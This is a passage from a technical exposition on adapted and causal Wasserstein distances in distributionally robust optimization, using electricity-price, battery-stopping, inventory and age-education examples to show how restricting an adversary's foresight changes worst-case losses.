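| (0, 0, −1) | (0, −0.1, 1.1) | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0.1, −1.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The cheapest ordinary coupling uses only the two pairs that cost 0.2, so the ordinary distance is 0.2.

Without foresight, the adversary cannot restrict the coupling to those pairs. The original noon price is always 0, so it gives no information about the evening price. To produce the perturbed distribution, the adversary must set the noon price to −0.1 on half of the days, chosen without knowing their evening prices. Half of the chosen days will have an evening price of −1. The adversary must raise it to 1.1 on those days, because a noon price of −0.1 is always followed by an evening price of 1.1 in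 the perturbed distribution. The same happens in reverse when the noon price is 0.1. All four pairs therefore have probability 1/4, and the average total price change is (0.2 + 2.2 + 2.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 1.2. This coupling also meets the condition in the other direction, so the adapted distance is 1.2.

Comparing what an observer can predict at noon gives the same figure. With the original prices, the observer expects 1 or −1 with equal probability. With the perturbed prices, the observer knows that the evening price will be, say, 1.1. Turning the first prediction into the second means moving half of the probability by 0.1 and the other half by 2.1, an average of 1.1. Adding the change of 0.1 at noon gives 1.2.

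If the adversary changes the prices by some other small amount e, the ordinary distance is 2e and the adapted distance is 1 + 2e. As e approaches 0, the ordinary distance also approaches 0, but the adapted distance stays above 1 because even a tiny difference in the noon price reveals the evening price.

The cost is much lower in the opposite direction. Suppose the original noon prices reveal the evening prices, and an adversary wants to make the noon price always 0. Setting every noon price to 0 takes no foresight, and the adversary can then adjust each evening price by 0.1, for a total cost of 0.2. The one-sided cost is thus 1.2 for adding the signal and 0.2 for removing it. Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues (2019), in *All Adapted Topologies are Equal*, note that the one-sided cost is not a true distance because it is not symmetric. This can be fixed by taking the larger of the two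 one-sided costs or by requiring two-sided couplings, as the adapted distance does. Both give 1.2 in this example.

### The worst case with and without foresight

Gao and colleagues then compare the worst cases for the loss |x₂ − x₃|, the gap between the noon and evening prices. This would be the error of a program that predicts the evening price by repeating the noon price. On the original days the error is always 1.

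For this comparison they use the limit of large p, in which the radius caps the change at every step. With a cap of 0.1, the adversary can always add 0.1 to the error in the evening by pushing the price further from zero. That takes no foresight, because the adversary can see the original evening price by then. The noon price is different:

| Noon price | Error when the evening price is 1.1 | Error when the evening price is −1.1 | Average error |
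|---|---|---|---|
| Always −0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Always 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Always 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| −0.1 before a high evening, 0.1 before a low one | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An adversary without foresight gains nothing by changing the noon price, since any change that increases the error on one kind of day reduces it equally on the other. Choosing the noon price at random doesn't help either. The worst-case error is 1.1 over the adapted ball and 1.2 over the ordinary ball. If nobody can foresee the evening price, half of the increase measured over the ordinary ball is a false alarm.

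### Deciding when to stop

Foresight matters more if a system has to decide when to act. Suppose the owner of a charged battery can sell the power at noon or wait until the evening. This is an optimal stopping problem, in which the decision-maker can use only what has happened so far to choose when to stop.

With the original prices, selling at noon brings 0 and waiting brings 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the best possible average is 0. With the perturbed prices, the owner can wait whenever the noon price is −0.1 and sell whenever it is 0.1. That brings 1.1 on half of the days and 0.1 on the others, or 0.6 on average. Much of this gain remains when the perturbation is tiny:

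| Size of the perturbation | Ordinary distance | Adapted distance | Best average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.501 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The best average jumps from 0 to more than 0.5 as soon as the noon prices differ at all, so the value of the stopping problem is discontinuous in the ordinary distance. *The geometry of the adapted Bures-Wasserstein space* (Acciaio, Bartl and colleagues, 2026) states that virtually any stochastic control problem has this defect, including problems of pricing and hedging. *Sensitivity of multiperiod optimization problems with respect to the adapted Wasserstein distance* (Bartl and Wiesel, 2023) explains that this happens because two processes can have very similar distributions but reveal completely different information. A decision-maker can then follow rules in one that are unavailable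 in the other.

In a robustness test, the adversary uses such signals to mislead the system. For example, a battery program might wait when the noon price is above 0, on the assumption that the price will keep rising, and otherwise sell at noon. With the original prices, it earns 0. With the perturbed prices, it sells at noon for −0.1 before every high evening and waits before every low one, then sells for −1.1, so it averages −0.6.

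An adversary with the same cap but no foresight can do much less harm. If it raises the noon price, the program waits and sells in the evening, when the price averages 0, or −0.1 after the adversary lowers it. If it lowers the noon price, the program sells at noon for −0.1. The worst average is −0.1, so the ordinary test overstates the possible loss sixfold.

The adapted distance prevents the jump in the best average price because a non-anticipative coupling lets a decision-maker transfer a rule from one process to another. *The Wasserstein Space of Stochastic Processes in Continuous Time* (2025) uses this argument to prove that stopping values change continuously. Suppose an owner faces the original prices but has a rule for the perturbed ones. At each step, the owner can use the coupling to generate an imaginary perturbed price, because the coupling needs only the original prices so far.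 The owner then applies the rule to the imaginary prices to decide when to sell. On average, the real and imaginary sale prices differ by no more than the average distance between the two price paths under the coupling.

In the example, a coin toss determines the imaginary noon price, so it gives the owner no information about the evening. The rule that earned 0.6 with the perturbed prices earns 0 with the original ones, a difference within the adapted distance of 1.2. Pflug and Pichler proved more generally that if the loss cannot change too steeply, the best values of two multistage decision problems differ by at most a constant times the nested distance between their processes.

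Other researchers had tried to solve the same problem by comparing predictions. To study stopping problems, Aldous compared the predictions that a process allows as it unfolds, and Hellwig did something similar for economic equilibria. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of steps, these approaches and the adapted distance agree on which sequences of processes converge. They also proved that this shared notion of closeness is the coarsest one under which the optimal value of every stopping problem with continuous, bounded rewards changes continuously, so a tester who needs that guarantee cannot use a coarser one.

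The guarantee applies to the best rule for each process, whereas most robustness tests keep the system fixed. A fixed program with a sharp threshold can still change its behavior abruptly. If the noon price rises from 0 to 0.000001 every day, both distances are tiny, but the battery program now waits every day. If evening prices averaged −0.5, waiting would cost the program half a cent a day. For trading, Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues give separate bounds for a trader who updates the strategy when the model changes and one who keeps the old strategy. The bound for the old strategy has an extra term and requires the trader's positions to change gradually with prices.

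### When the early signal is real

*Duality of causal distributionally robust optimization* (Jiang, 2024) describes the adapted ball as excluding models that can only come from an "anticipative" perturbation of the reference model. What counts as anticipation thus depends on the reference model. If that model omits a real-world signal, the ball may exclude the true process.

Suppose some power plants take hours to start. When their operators expect high demand in the evening, they start the plants before noon, and the extra supply lowers the noon price slightly. The prices that seemed to require foresight are now the real ones, and the tester's original price model is wrong. The battery program actually loses 0.6 cents a day on average. The ordinary test would have found this failure, but the adapted test with a cap of 0.1 reports a worst case of −0.1.

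A tester can lose such a signal just by rounding the data. Noon prices of −0.1 and 0.1 cents both become 0 when rounded to whole cents. Some methods for building a reference model also merge nearby values on purpose. Gao and colleagues give an example where every positive value becomes 5 and every negative value becomes −5.

Leaving the values unmerged creates the opposite problem. Prices recorded to many decimal places almost never repeat, so each noon price in the data is followed by exactly one evening price. In a model built from these records, anyone who knows the noon price also knows the evening price. Gao and colleagues note that if every sequence is already distinguishable at the first uncertain step, the adapted worst case is the same as the ordinary one. The restriction then excludes nothing. How coarsely the tester groups the data therefore determines what the adversary can know,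 and a grouping that is convenient for computation may misrepresent this.

The signal may also be missing from the recorded values altogether. Acciaio and colleagues describe two processes that are both 0 at the first step and have the same normal distribution, with variance 2, at the second. In one, the second value is the sum of two independent shocks, the first of which is known at step one. In the other, nothing known at step one helps to predict the second value. The ordinary distance between them is 0 because the values have the same distribution. The adapted distance, which also accounts for what is known at each step, is about 1.08 for p = 2 by their formula. A tester could not identify the real process from any amount of price data and would also have to find out who knew what at each step.

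If someone does have advance information, the tester can give it to the adversary. Acciaio, Backhoff Veraguas and Zalashko (2017), in *Causal optimal transport and its links to enlargement of filtrations*, study couplings in which one side has more information than the observed path provides, such as a quantity known from the start. They use transport costs to bound the value of this extra information in stopping and control problems.

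In the price example, suppose the adversary has a forecast at noon of whether the evening price will be high or low. With the same cap of 0.1, the worst cases depend on how often the forecast is right:

| Forecast is right | Worst average error when predicting the evening price | Worst average earnings of the battery program |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| 80% of the time | 1.16 | −0.40 |
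| 100% of the time | 1.20 | −0.60 |

When the forecast is 80% accurate, the adversary sets the noon price to −0.1 if the forecast is "high" and to 0.1 if it is "low". The prediction error is 1.2 on four days out of five and 1.0 on the fifth, which averages 1.16. The battery program sells for −0.1 after a "high" forecast. After a "low" forecast, it waits and receives −0.7 on average. A tester who is unsure how much an adversary could know can calculate the worst case for several levels of accuracy instead of choosing between no foresight and perfect foresight.

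The noon price may also influence the evening price, and so predict it even without early information. If a low noon price leads some plants to shut down for the day, supply will be short in the evening and the price will rise. A saboteur who pushes the noon price down by 0.1 could then cause the high evening price without foreseeing anything. The adapted distance counts the whole evening change in the perturbation, so a small radius excludes this attack. To include the attack and count only the 0.1 push, the tester would need a model of how one price affects the other, such as a structural causal model.

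### Attacks that hide a signal

The two-sided condition can also exclude attacks that need no foresight. Suppose again that the real noon price reveals the evening price, and that an attacker manipulates the market so that the noon price is always 0. The evening prices stay at 1.1 and −1.1. The attacker changes each day's prices by only 0.1, and the coupling is non-anticipative from the original prices to the perturbed ones.

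It fails the condition in the other direction. The perturbed noon price is 0 every day, but the original noon price still determines the perturbed evening price. The two-sided coupling that minimizes the distance has to pair the days at random, which gives a distance of 1.2. An adapted ball with a radius of 0.1 therefore excludes an attack that a one-sided ball of the same radius includes.

For many tests this makes no difference, because the adversary can meet the two-sided condition by leaving a trace of the original price. For example, the noon price could be −0.000001 before a high evening price and 0.000001 before a low one. Bartl and Wiesel use this method to approximate any one-sided coupling by a two-sided one, hiding each original value in the last decimals of the perturbed value. A system whose loss varies smoothly with prices will do about as badly with the trace as without it.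 Jiang proved that, under a mild continuity condition, the one-sided and two-sided worst-case expected losses are equal.

The difference matters if the decision-maker works out the best rule for the perturbed prices. A battery owner who can read the trace still knows when to wait, and earns about 0.55 a day, compared with 0.6 before the attack. If the noon price is exactly 0 every day, the most the owner can earn is 0. A tester needs the one-sided ball to measure how much losing an early warning would reduce the earnings of even an owner who adapts to the loss.

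## Computing the worst case without foresight

The price examples had few enough options to compare by hand. In a day of hourly readings, the adversary's best change at each of the 24 steps depends on its earlier changes and on what may happen later. Gao and colleagues, and independently Jiang, showed how to split the search for the worst case into one-step problems and solve them backward from the last step.

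### Working backward from the last step

Write x₁, …, x_T for the original values, y₁, …, y_T for the perturbed ones and f(y) for the loss. Instead of limiting the total change directly, the method charges the adversary a price λ for each unit of transport cost. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. For every possible history and every original value x_T, find the y_T that gives the highest loss after subtracting the charge.
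2. Average the results over x_T, using its probabilities given the earlier original values. This gives the adversary's expected result from each history.
3. Go back one step, choose y_{T−1} to maximize that expected result minus the charge for changing x_{T−1}, and average again. Repeat until the first step.

For two steps, the final number is:

U(λ) = E over x₁ [ max over y₁ { −λ|y₁ − x₁|^p + E over x₂ given x₁ [ max over y₂ { f(y₁, y₂) − λ|y₂ − x₂|^p } ] } ]

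The worst case within radius δ is then:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λδ^p + U(λ) ]

The minimization sets λ high enough to keep the adversary's changes within the radius, but low enough that the adversary uses the whole radius.

With foresight, the formula takes both maxima after x₁ and x₂ are known and averages only at the end. An average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of an average, so removing foresight cannot raise the result.

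Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Let the loss be their product, f = x₁x₂, which averages 0, and let p = 2. At the last step, the best choice is y₂ = x₂ + y₁/(2λ), which gives y₁x₂ + y₁²/(4λ) after the charge. Averaging over x₂ removes the first term. The best first value is then y₁ = x₁ · 4λ²/(4λ² − 1), and the recursion gives:

U(λ) = λ / (4λ² − 1), for λ > 1/2

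At lower values of λ, the adversary can gain without limit. For a radius of 1, the minimizing λ is about 0.87 and the worst average loss is 1.30. The adversary multiplies x₁ by 1.5 and adds 0.87x₁ to x₂. With foresight, U(λ) is exactly twice as large for every λ, and the worst average loss is 1.67.

If the radius instead caps the change at every step, no price is necessary. Each maximum simply runs over the values within the cap.

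The recursion can still require a lot of computation, because the adversary's best move may depend on both the original and the perturbed history. With ten possible values per step, there are 10¹⁰ combinations of the two histories after five steps. Gao and colleagues show that the recursion doesn't have to track the original history if the reference model treats the steps as independent.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

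The recursion computes the one-sided worst case. The two-sided condition of the adapted distance is harder to handle because its ball is not convex, so a mixture of two distributions in the ball can lie outside it. Gao and colleagues say that this happens with three or more stages, counting the known starting value as a stage, so two uncertain steps are enough.

For example, suppose the noon price is 0.1 before an evening price of −1, and −0.1 before an evening price of 1, with equal probability. One attack changes the noon price from 0.1 to 0, and another from −0.1 to 0. Each attack changes the noon price by 0.1 on half of the days, so for p = 1 the adapted distance is 0.05. After either attack, the noon price still determines the evening price. In an equal mixture of the two perturbed distributions, the noon price is 0 on half of the days, and on those days the evening price is equally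 likely to be −1 or 1. The mixture's adapted distance from the original is 0.55.

The usual duality argument, which replaces the radius with a penalty, needs a convex set. Gao and colleagues report that earlier algorithms searched numerically over distributions and saved time by fixing the possible values and changing only their probabilities. Such a search cannot consider any price that is missing from the original model.

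The one-sided ball is convex, so the adversary in the example can toss a coin to choose between the two attacks, at an average cost of 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore solve the one-sided problem first, then extend the result to the two-sided ball by leaving a trace of the original values.

Jiang's version of this result requires that the loss and the transport cost be continuous and grow no faster than a power of the values. It also requires that every possible value have other possible values arbitrarily close to it, so it does not cover categorical or integer-valued variables.

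These conditions matter for a program that treats a noon price of exactly 0 as missing data and then fails. In the example, a one-sided adversary with a cap of 0.1 can set every noon price to 0 and make the program fail every day. A two-sided adversary can do this only before high evening prices or only before low ones, so the program fails on at most half the days. Leaving a trace doesn't help the adversary, because a price of 0.000001 does not trigger the failure. If the market quotes prices only in tenths of a cent, the adversary cannot leave a trace. In such cases, a tester who wants to include attacks that hide a signal should use the one-sided result.

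### Losses for which foresight is worthless

The restriction sometimes makes no difference. Jiang gives the example of a financial contract that pays the amount by which a later price exceeds a fixed level, minus the amount by which an earlier price exceeds it. If the transport cost is also a sum over steps, the best change to each price depends only on that price, so knowing later prices does not help.

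In *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with causality constraint and structural information*, Han (2022) proves the same for losses and costs that separate into one term per step. With a linear loss and a squared cost, the worst case shifts every observed sequence by a constant. The shifted sequences keep all the noise of the originals, and Han considers some of them unrealistic. To exclude the unrealistic ones, he also restricts the alternatives to a model with a chosen structure, such as a standard model of volatility with unknown parameters. He warns that there is no universal rule for choosing the structure.

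### The averaged gradient

For small perturbations, a formula can replace the recursion. Bartl and Wiesel prove that for p > 1 and a smooth loss, as the radius r approaches 0:

worst case ≈ E[f] + r · ( E|G₁|^q + … + E|G_T|^q )^(1/q)

G_t = E[ ∂f/∂x_t given x₁, …, x_t ]

q = p/(p − 1)

The derivative ∂f/∂x_t measures how much the loss changes when the value at step t changes slightly. It may depend on future values, so G_t averages it over all continuations of the observed past. With foresight, the derivative replaces G_t. The factor that multiplies r is called the sensitivity.

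For f = x₁x₂, the derivative at the first step is x₂ and the derivative at the second is x₁. With p = 2, q is also 2, and the sensitivity with foresight is the square root of E[x₂²] + E[x₁²], or √2. Without foresight, the derivative at the first step averages to 0 because x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The derivative at the second step stays x₁ because the adversary already knows x₁ when it changes x₂. The sensitivity is therefore 1.

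For a radius of 0.1, an adversary with foresight adds about 0.07x₂ to the first value and 0.07x₁ to the second, which raises the average loss to 0.14. An adversary without foresight leaves the first value unchanged and adds 0.1x₁ to the second, for an average loss of 0.10.

Solving the recursion exactly shows how far these approximations hold:

| Radius | Without foresight: formula | Without foresight: exact | With foresight: formula | With foresight: exact |
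|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.41 | 1.67 |

At a radius of 1, the formula misses almost a quarter of the worst case without foresight.

Bartl and Wiesel extend the formula to decision-makers who work out a new best rule after the perturbation. Under additional conditions, including that the original problem has only one best rule, the tester can calculate the derivatives with the original decisions held fixed, and so does not have to solve the decision problem again for every perturbed distribution.

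*Sensitivity of causal distributionally robust optimization* (Jiang and Obłój, 2024) derives a similar formula with a different transport cost, which measures changes to the increments between steps. Changing the first increment moves both x₁ and x₂, so an error that persists, such as a meter losing its calibration, is counted only once. For the same loss, the sensitivities become √2 without foresight and √3 with it. The tester therefore has to decide whether errors are separate or persistent before comparing sensitivities.

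They also consider markets where the perturbed prices must remain a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value, so the adversary cannot add a drift that traders could predict. Suppose a price starts at 0 and takes two independent steps of 1 or −1, and the loss is again the product of the two prices. With p = 2, requiring a martingale lowers the sensitivity from √5 (about 2.24) to 2.

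### A gradient attack on sequences

Projected gradient descent normally computes the gradient from the complete input. On a recorded sequence, it therefore lets later values determine the changes to earlier ones. In the proof of their formula, Bartl and Wiesel construct a nearly worst perturbation in which the change at step t depends only on values known by then. The following procedure for p = 2 is an inference from that proof:

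1. At step t, take the original values observed so far and use a model of the process to sample many continuations.
2. Combine each continuation with the perturbed values so far, and compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the value at step t.
3. Average these derivatives and change the value in proportion to the average.
4. Observe the next original value and repeat.

The scale of the changes must be the same for all sequences, and is chosen so that the average total cost equals the radius. Rescaling the changes to each sequence separately after it ends would let later values affect earlier changes.

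The sampled continuations must not include the one that actually occurred, since even a weight of one in ten would reveal part of the future. Using too few samples can also waste part of the radius. In the example, the derivative at the first step is 1 or −1 at random, so a single sample sends the adversary in a random direction. With 25 samples, the average still typically differs from 0 by about 0.2.

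For larger radii, the continuations should also include the adversary's later changes. At a radius of 1, an attack that ignores them computes a gradient of 0 at the first step, leaves x₁ unchanged and reaches an average loss of 1.00. The exact worst case is 1.30, because a larger first value makes the later change more damaging. The simpler attack therefore underestimates the worst case even though its search set is correct.

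Han's version of the duality result suggests a way to check an attack program for foresight. He writes the restriction to non-anticipative attacks as a set of equations, each requiring a product to average 0. One factor is a function of the perturbed values so far. The other is the difference between some function of the whole original sequence and its expected value given the past. Han trains neural networks to approximate the functions that enforce these equations, but a tester could instead check a few of the equations on the attack's output. In the example, the attack with foresight sets y₁ to x₁ + 0.07x₂, so it fails the check because the product y₁x₂ averages 0.07 rather than 0.

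### Attacks in real time

An attacker who plays noise at a voice assistant while somebody is speaking must choose each sound before hearing the rest of the sentence. The attacker could sample likely continuations as above, but this may take too long. Another option is to train a program in advance, on recorded speech, to choose the next sound from the speech so far. Training then averages over continuations, provided the program never receives the rest of the recording as input.

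Delays reduce the available information further. If the attack needs one step to compute its response, G_t must average over everything after step t − 1. For f = x₁x₂, the sensitivities are:

| What the attacker knows when changing a value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence | 1.41 |
| Values up to that step | 1 |
| Values up to the previous step | 1 |
| Nothing about this sequence | 0 |

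A one-step delay does not weaken this attacker, because the useful change to x₂ depends only on x₁. The last row describes an attacker who prepares one fixed perturbation and adds it to every input. Many real systems will have nonzero sensitivity even to this attacker. A tester can calculate all four cases from the same gradients by changing which values the average holds fixed.

### Adversaries that see the system's action

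The adversary may also know what the system is doing. Gao and colleagues derive a recursion for finding the best policy or testing a fixed one, assuming that the reference model's steps are independent. At each step, the adversary perturbs the data, and the system sees the result before choosing its action. In other settings the adversary moves second. For example, a trader may see an order and move the price before it is filled.

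Suppose a trading program must buy or sell one unit that is worth 0, and an adversary can move the price by up to 0.1 in either direction:

| Order of events | Worst average gain |
|---|---|
| The program sees the perturbed price, then chooses | 0 |
| The program tosses a coin, and the adversary sets the price without seeing the result | 0 |
| The adversary sees the program's choice, then sets the price | −0.1 |

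In the second case, the recursion averages the loss over the coin toss before the adversary maximizes it. In the third, the adversary maximizes the loss separately for each result of the toss. Seeing the action therefore raises the worst case for the same mathematical reason that foresight does, but without requiring knowledge of the future.

If a program follows a fixed rule and the adversary knows the rule and the data it uses, hiding the program's action gives no protection, because the adversary can calculate it. Randomizing the action helps only while the result stays secret. Over several steps, the adversary may learn each action after a delay, and the recursion then has to include those past actions in the history.

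If the program acts at random, a test that perturbs a set of price sequences before running the program on them cannot represent the third case, because the price has to depend on a coin toss that happens during the run. If other parties can see the system's actions in deployment, the test therefore misses scenarios that could occur.

### Estimating the process from samples

All these methods need the probabilities of what comes next given the past. Raw recorded sequences give poor estimates because they almost never repeat, like prices with many decimals.

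The error is easy to calculate for f = x₁x₂. Suppose tiny measurement errors make every recorded x₁ unique. The average of x₂ over all days with the same x₁ is then just the one recorded x₂, and the estimated sensitivity is √2 instead of 1. If the tester groups similar values of x₁, with n days in each group, the average of x₂ in a group typically differs from 0 by 1/√n. The square of the estimated sensitivity then averages 1 + 1/n:

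| Days in each group | Typical estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.005 |

The adapted empirical measure uses this kind of grouping. At each step, it replaces every recorded value with the nearest of a few central values, then counts how often each grouped history leads to each next value. The raw data do not converge to the true process in adapted distance as the number of sequences grows, but Gao and colleagues note that the grouped estimate does under suitable conditions.

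Raw sequences can still give the correct expected loss in the limit if the radius shrinks toward 0 as data accumulate. That helps a planner who uses the radius only to cover sampling error. In a robustness test, the radius usually stays fixed because it represents an attack or a fault, so raw sequences still give the adversary foresight.

### Choosing the radius

For p = 1, Gao and colleagues give a radius large enough to cover the sampling error with a chosen probability. They assume that extreme values are very rare and that similar histories lead to similar next-step distributions. In the simplest case, with N recorded sequences, the radius has the form:

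δ_N = A · N^(−1/2) + K · N^(−1/(Dm))

A depends on the chosen probability, K is a constant, and m is the number of uncertain steps. D is 2 for one variable per step, 3 for two, and the number of variables for three or more. With one variable and two uncertain steps, halving the second term takes 16 times as much data. With 24 steps, it takes about 280 trillion (2⁴⁸) times as much. The bound is therefore of little practical use for long sequences unless the tester knows more about the process. The bound depends less on sequence length if the steps are independent, and a structural causal model can remove its dependence on the number of variables.

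A radius that covers sampling error doesn't measure how far an attacker or a faulty sensor can move the data, so the tester has to estimate that separately. Suppose a meter can be wrong by up to 0.1 in each of 24 hourly readings. With p = 2, a ball that includes the largest possible error on every reading needs a radius of √(24 × 0.01), or about 0.49. But the same ball lets the adversary change a single reading by 4.9 on 1% of days. If the meter can never be wrong by that much, any resulting failure is a false alarm, and a cap of 0.1 per reading describes the fault better.

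The exponent p can also determine whether robust optimization has any effect. Gao and colleagues study linear planning problems in which only the required quantities, such as demand, are uncertain. The robust plan is the same as the ordinary one when p = 1, but it protects against extreme perturbations when each change is capped.

### Results on inventory decisions

Experiments have tested whether removing the adversary's foresight leads to better decisions. In *Decision-making with Side Information*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues use the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. The seller sees features such as location and weather in the first step and demand in the second. A non-anticipative adversary may change the features but cannot base those changes on the demand, which is still unknown.

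The researchers trained ordering rules on simulated data with 10 to 300 distinct sets of feature values and 1 to 100 demand observations for each set. One rule protected against the ordinary Wasserstein ball and the other against the one-sided ball. In both cases, the adversary could change only the features. The researchers chose the settings by cross-validation, then compared the rules' average costs on 10,000 new cases.

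With one observation per set, the two methods are equivalent, so they performed identically. With more observations, the rule without foresight did better, especially when running out of stock cost more than ordering too much. The advantage was clearest with 3 or 10 observations per set and shrank with 30 or 100. Yang and colleagues suggest that when many observations share the same features, even the ordinary worst case barely distorts the relationship between features and demand. The advantage generally grew with the number of distinct sets.

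Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, combine the one-sided restriction with a term that spreads the worst case over a continuous range of values. They tune the price λ directly instead of the radius. Their score is 0% for ordinary training without protection and 100% for a seller with perfect information:

| Observations per set of features | Average score, p = 1 | Average score, p = 2 |
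|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 45.7% | 42.7% |
| 10 | 42.3% | 36.2% |

The highest scores come from the case in which the restriction has no effect, so they cannot be evidence for it. The lower scores don't count against it either, because the total number of observations ranged from 20 to 100 in every row, so more observations per set meant fewer distinct sets to learn from. The relevant comparison is with the unrestricted version of the same method, using 5 or 10 observations per set. Zhang and Wang report that their restricted versions scored higher on average than the unrestricted version and the other robust methods in nearly all configurations.

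## Respecting a causal graph and its equations

The inventory experiments restricted the adversary by the order in which the seller learned things. This restriction still lets a change to one variable depend on any earlier variable, even one that has no influence on it. A tester who knows which variables cause which can exclude more perturbations, and one who also knows the equations can exclude even more.

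### Couplings that respect a graph

Suppose a lending model uses age, education and savings. Age affects the other two, but education does not affect savings. If the tester lists the variables in that order and requires only that couplings be non-anticipative, the adversary may lower savings only for highly educated applicants.

Cheridito and Eckstein (2023), in *Optimal transport and Wasserstein distances for causal models*, exclude such changes. They call a coupling G-causal if it has the form:

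Y_i = g_i(X_i, X_pa(i), Y_pa(i), U_i)

X is the original record, Y is the perturbed one, and pa(i) is the set of direct causes of variable i in the graph G. Each g_i can be any rule, and the U_i are random numbers independent of each other and of the original record. Perturbed savings may therefore depend on original savings, original and perturbed age, and chance, but not on education.

The G-causal distance is the lowest transport cost among couplings that meet this condition in both directions. If the graph has an arrow from every variable to every later one, it equals the adapted distance. If arrows run both ways between every pair of variables, every coupling qualifies and it equals the ordinary distance. If the graph has no arrows, the adversary has to change each variable without regard to the others.

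Cheridito and Eckstein prove that removing arrows from the causal graph can only shrink the ball of a given radius. A tester who wrongly omits an arrow may therefore miss plausible scenarios, and adding an unnecessary arrow may cause false alarms by letting implausible scenarios into the search.

They also show that the distance can violate the triangle inequality, so the distance from P to R may be greater than the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. A tester who has measured two small successive shifts therefore cannot add them to get a radius that covers both.

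### Changing the noise terms

The graph says that age affects education but not by how much. Ehyaei and colleagues add this information by using the equations of the structural causal model (SCM). Take their age and education model with α = 0.5 and a person with age 1 and education 0.7. The procedure has three steps:

1. Recover the noise terms. U_A is 1, and U_E is 0.7 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.2.
2. Change each noise term separately, for example by raising U_A to 1.3 and lowering U_E to −0.1.
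3. Put the new noise terms through the equations. Age becomes 1.3 and education becomes 0.5 × 1.3 − 0.1 = 0.55.

A search that changed the two columns directly by the same amounts would give age 1.3 and education 0.4. With a cap of 0.3 on each change, the most extreme records are:

| Direction of the changes | Age and education, columns changed directly | Age and education, noise terms changed |
|---|---|---|
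| Both up | 1.3 and 1.00 | 1.3 and 1.15 |
| Age up, education down | 1.3 and 0.40 | 1.3 and 0.55 |
| Age down, education up | 0.7 and 1.00 | 0.7 and 0.85 |
| Both down | 0.7 and 0.40 | 0.7 and 0.25 |

Changing the noise terms makes it harder to move age and education in opposite directions and easier to move them together. The new search set therefore includes records that the cap on the columns excluded, such as the one with age 1.3 and education 1.15.

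This procedure suits real changes in people's lives, which affect other variables, but not errors in the records. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's age, the recorded education stays the same, so a tester who wants to cover typing errors still has to change the columns directly.

To extend the idea to whole distributions, Ehyaei and colleagues convert the original and perturbed records into noise terms, u and w. A coupling is structural causal if it then splits into a separate coupling for each noise term:

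π(u, w) = π₁(u₁, w₁) × … × π_n(u_n, w_n)

The structural causal distance is the least cost of such a coupling. The perturbed distribution must follow the same equations as the original, again with independent noise. The adversary can therefore change the distribution of age and the part of education that age does not explain, but cannot change α.

This last restriction is severe, because if a school reform lowers α from 0.5 to 0.4, the new distribution lies outside the structural ball at every radius. A G-causal ball can include it. Cheridito and Eckstein prove that small changes to the equations or the noise move a distribution only a small G-causal distance, as long as the outputs of the original equations don't change too steeply with their inputs. In this example, education changes by 0.08 on average if everyone keeps the same noise terms, so a radius of 0.08 is enough to include the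 new distribution when p = 1.

### The nesting of the four balls

For the same radius, Ehyaei and colleagues prove that:

structural ball ⊆ G-causal ball ⊆ adapted ball ⊆ ordinary ball

Each additional piece of causal knowledge removes some couplings. The minimum distance over the remaining couplings can only increase, so fewer distributions fit within the radius.

The result assumes that the order of the variables agrees with the graph and that both distributions come from the same equations with independent noise. The equations must have additive noise, so that subtracting the effect of a variable's causes recovers its noise term. All four balls must also use the same cost function, and the paper assumes one that sums separate contributions from the noise terms. The two search sets in the table of records were not nested because one capped changes to the columns and the other capped changes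 to the noise.

The case α = 0, in which age has no effect on education, is simple enough to solve exactly. Let the loss be (A − E)², the squared gap between age and education, and let p = 2. The worst-case average losses are:

| Radius | Equations known, or no arrow in the graph | Arrow from age to education | No causal restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.29 | 2.36 | 2.42 |
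| 0.4 | 3.29 | 3.66 | 3.92 |

An unrestricted adversary widens the gap between each person's age and education. If someone's age is above their education, it raises the age and lowers the education. If the causal graph has an arrow from age to education, the change in age can no longer depend on education, but the change in education can still depend on age. If the adversary must respect the equations, each change can depend only on the variable's own value. Its best strategy is then to spread both variables out, which at a radius of 0.1 means multiplying each by 1.07.

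The difference between the first two columns of losses comes from an arrow in the graph that has no effect in the data. The arrow lets the adversary create a relationship between age and education where none exists. Ehyaei and colleagues object to using the graph alone for this reason, since a graph treats a very weak influence the same as a strong one. Whether the new relationship is a false alarm depends on whether the equations could change in deployment.

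### The age and education experiment

Ehyaei and colleagues compared the structural and G-causal balls in a simulation of this model with values of α between −1 and 1. Nobody had a direct method for computing the G-causal distance, so they generated random normal couplings that respected the graph. They sampled 10,000 distributions from each ball and took the highest average loss in each sample. The table shows by what percentage the G-causal maximum exceeded the structural one, with x and y standing for the two variables:

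| Radius | Loss x − y | Loss x + y | Loss (x − y)² | Loss (x + y)² | Loss x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.70% | 0.722% | 5.54% | 1.10% | 2.46% |
| 0.2 | 6.35% | 0.730% | 12.9% | 1.32% | 5.15% |
| 0.3 | 9.95% | 0.830% | 22.0% | 1.68% | 7.53% |
| 0.4 | 13.6% | 1.05% | 29.6% | 1.86% | 11.2% |

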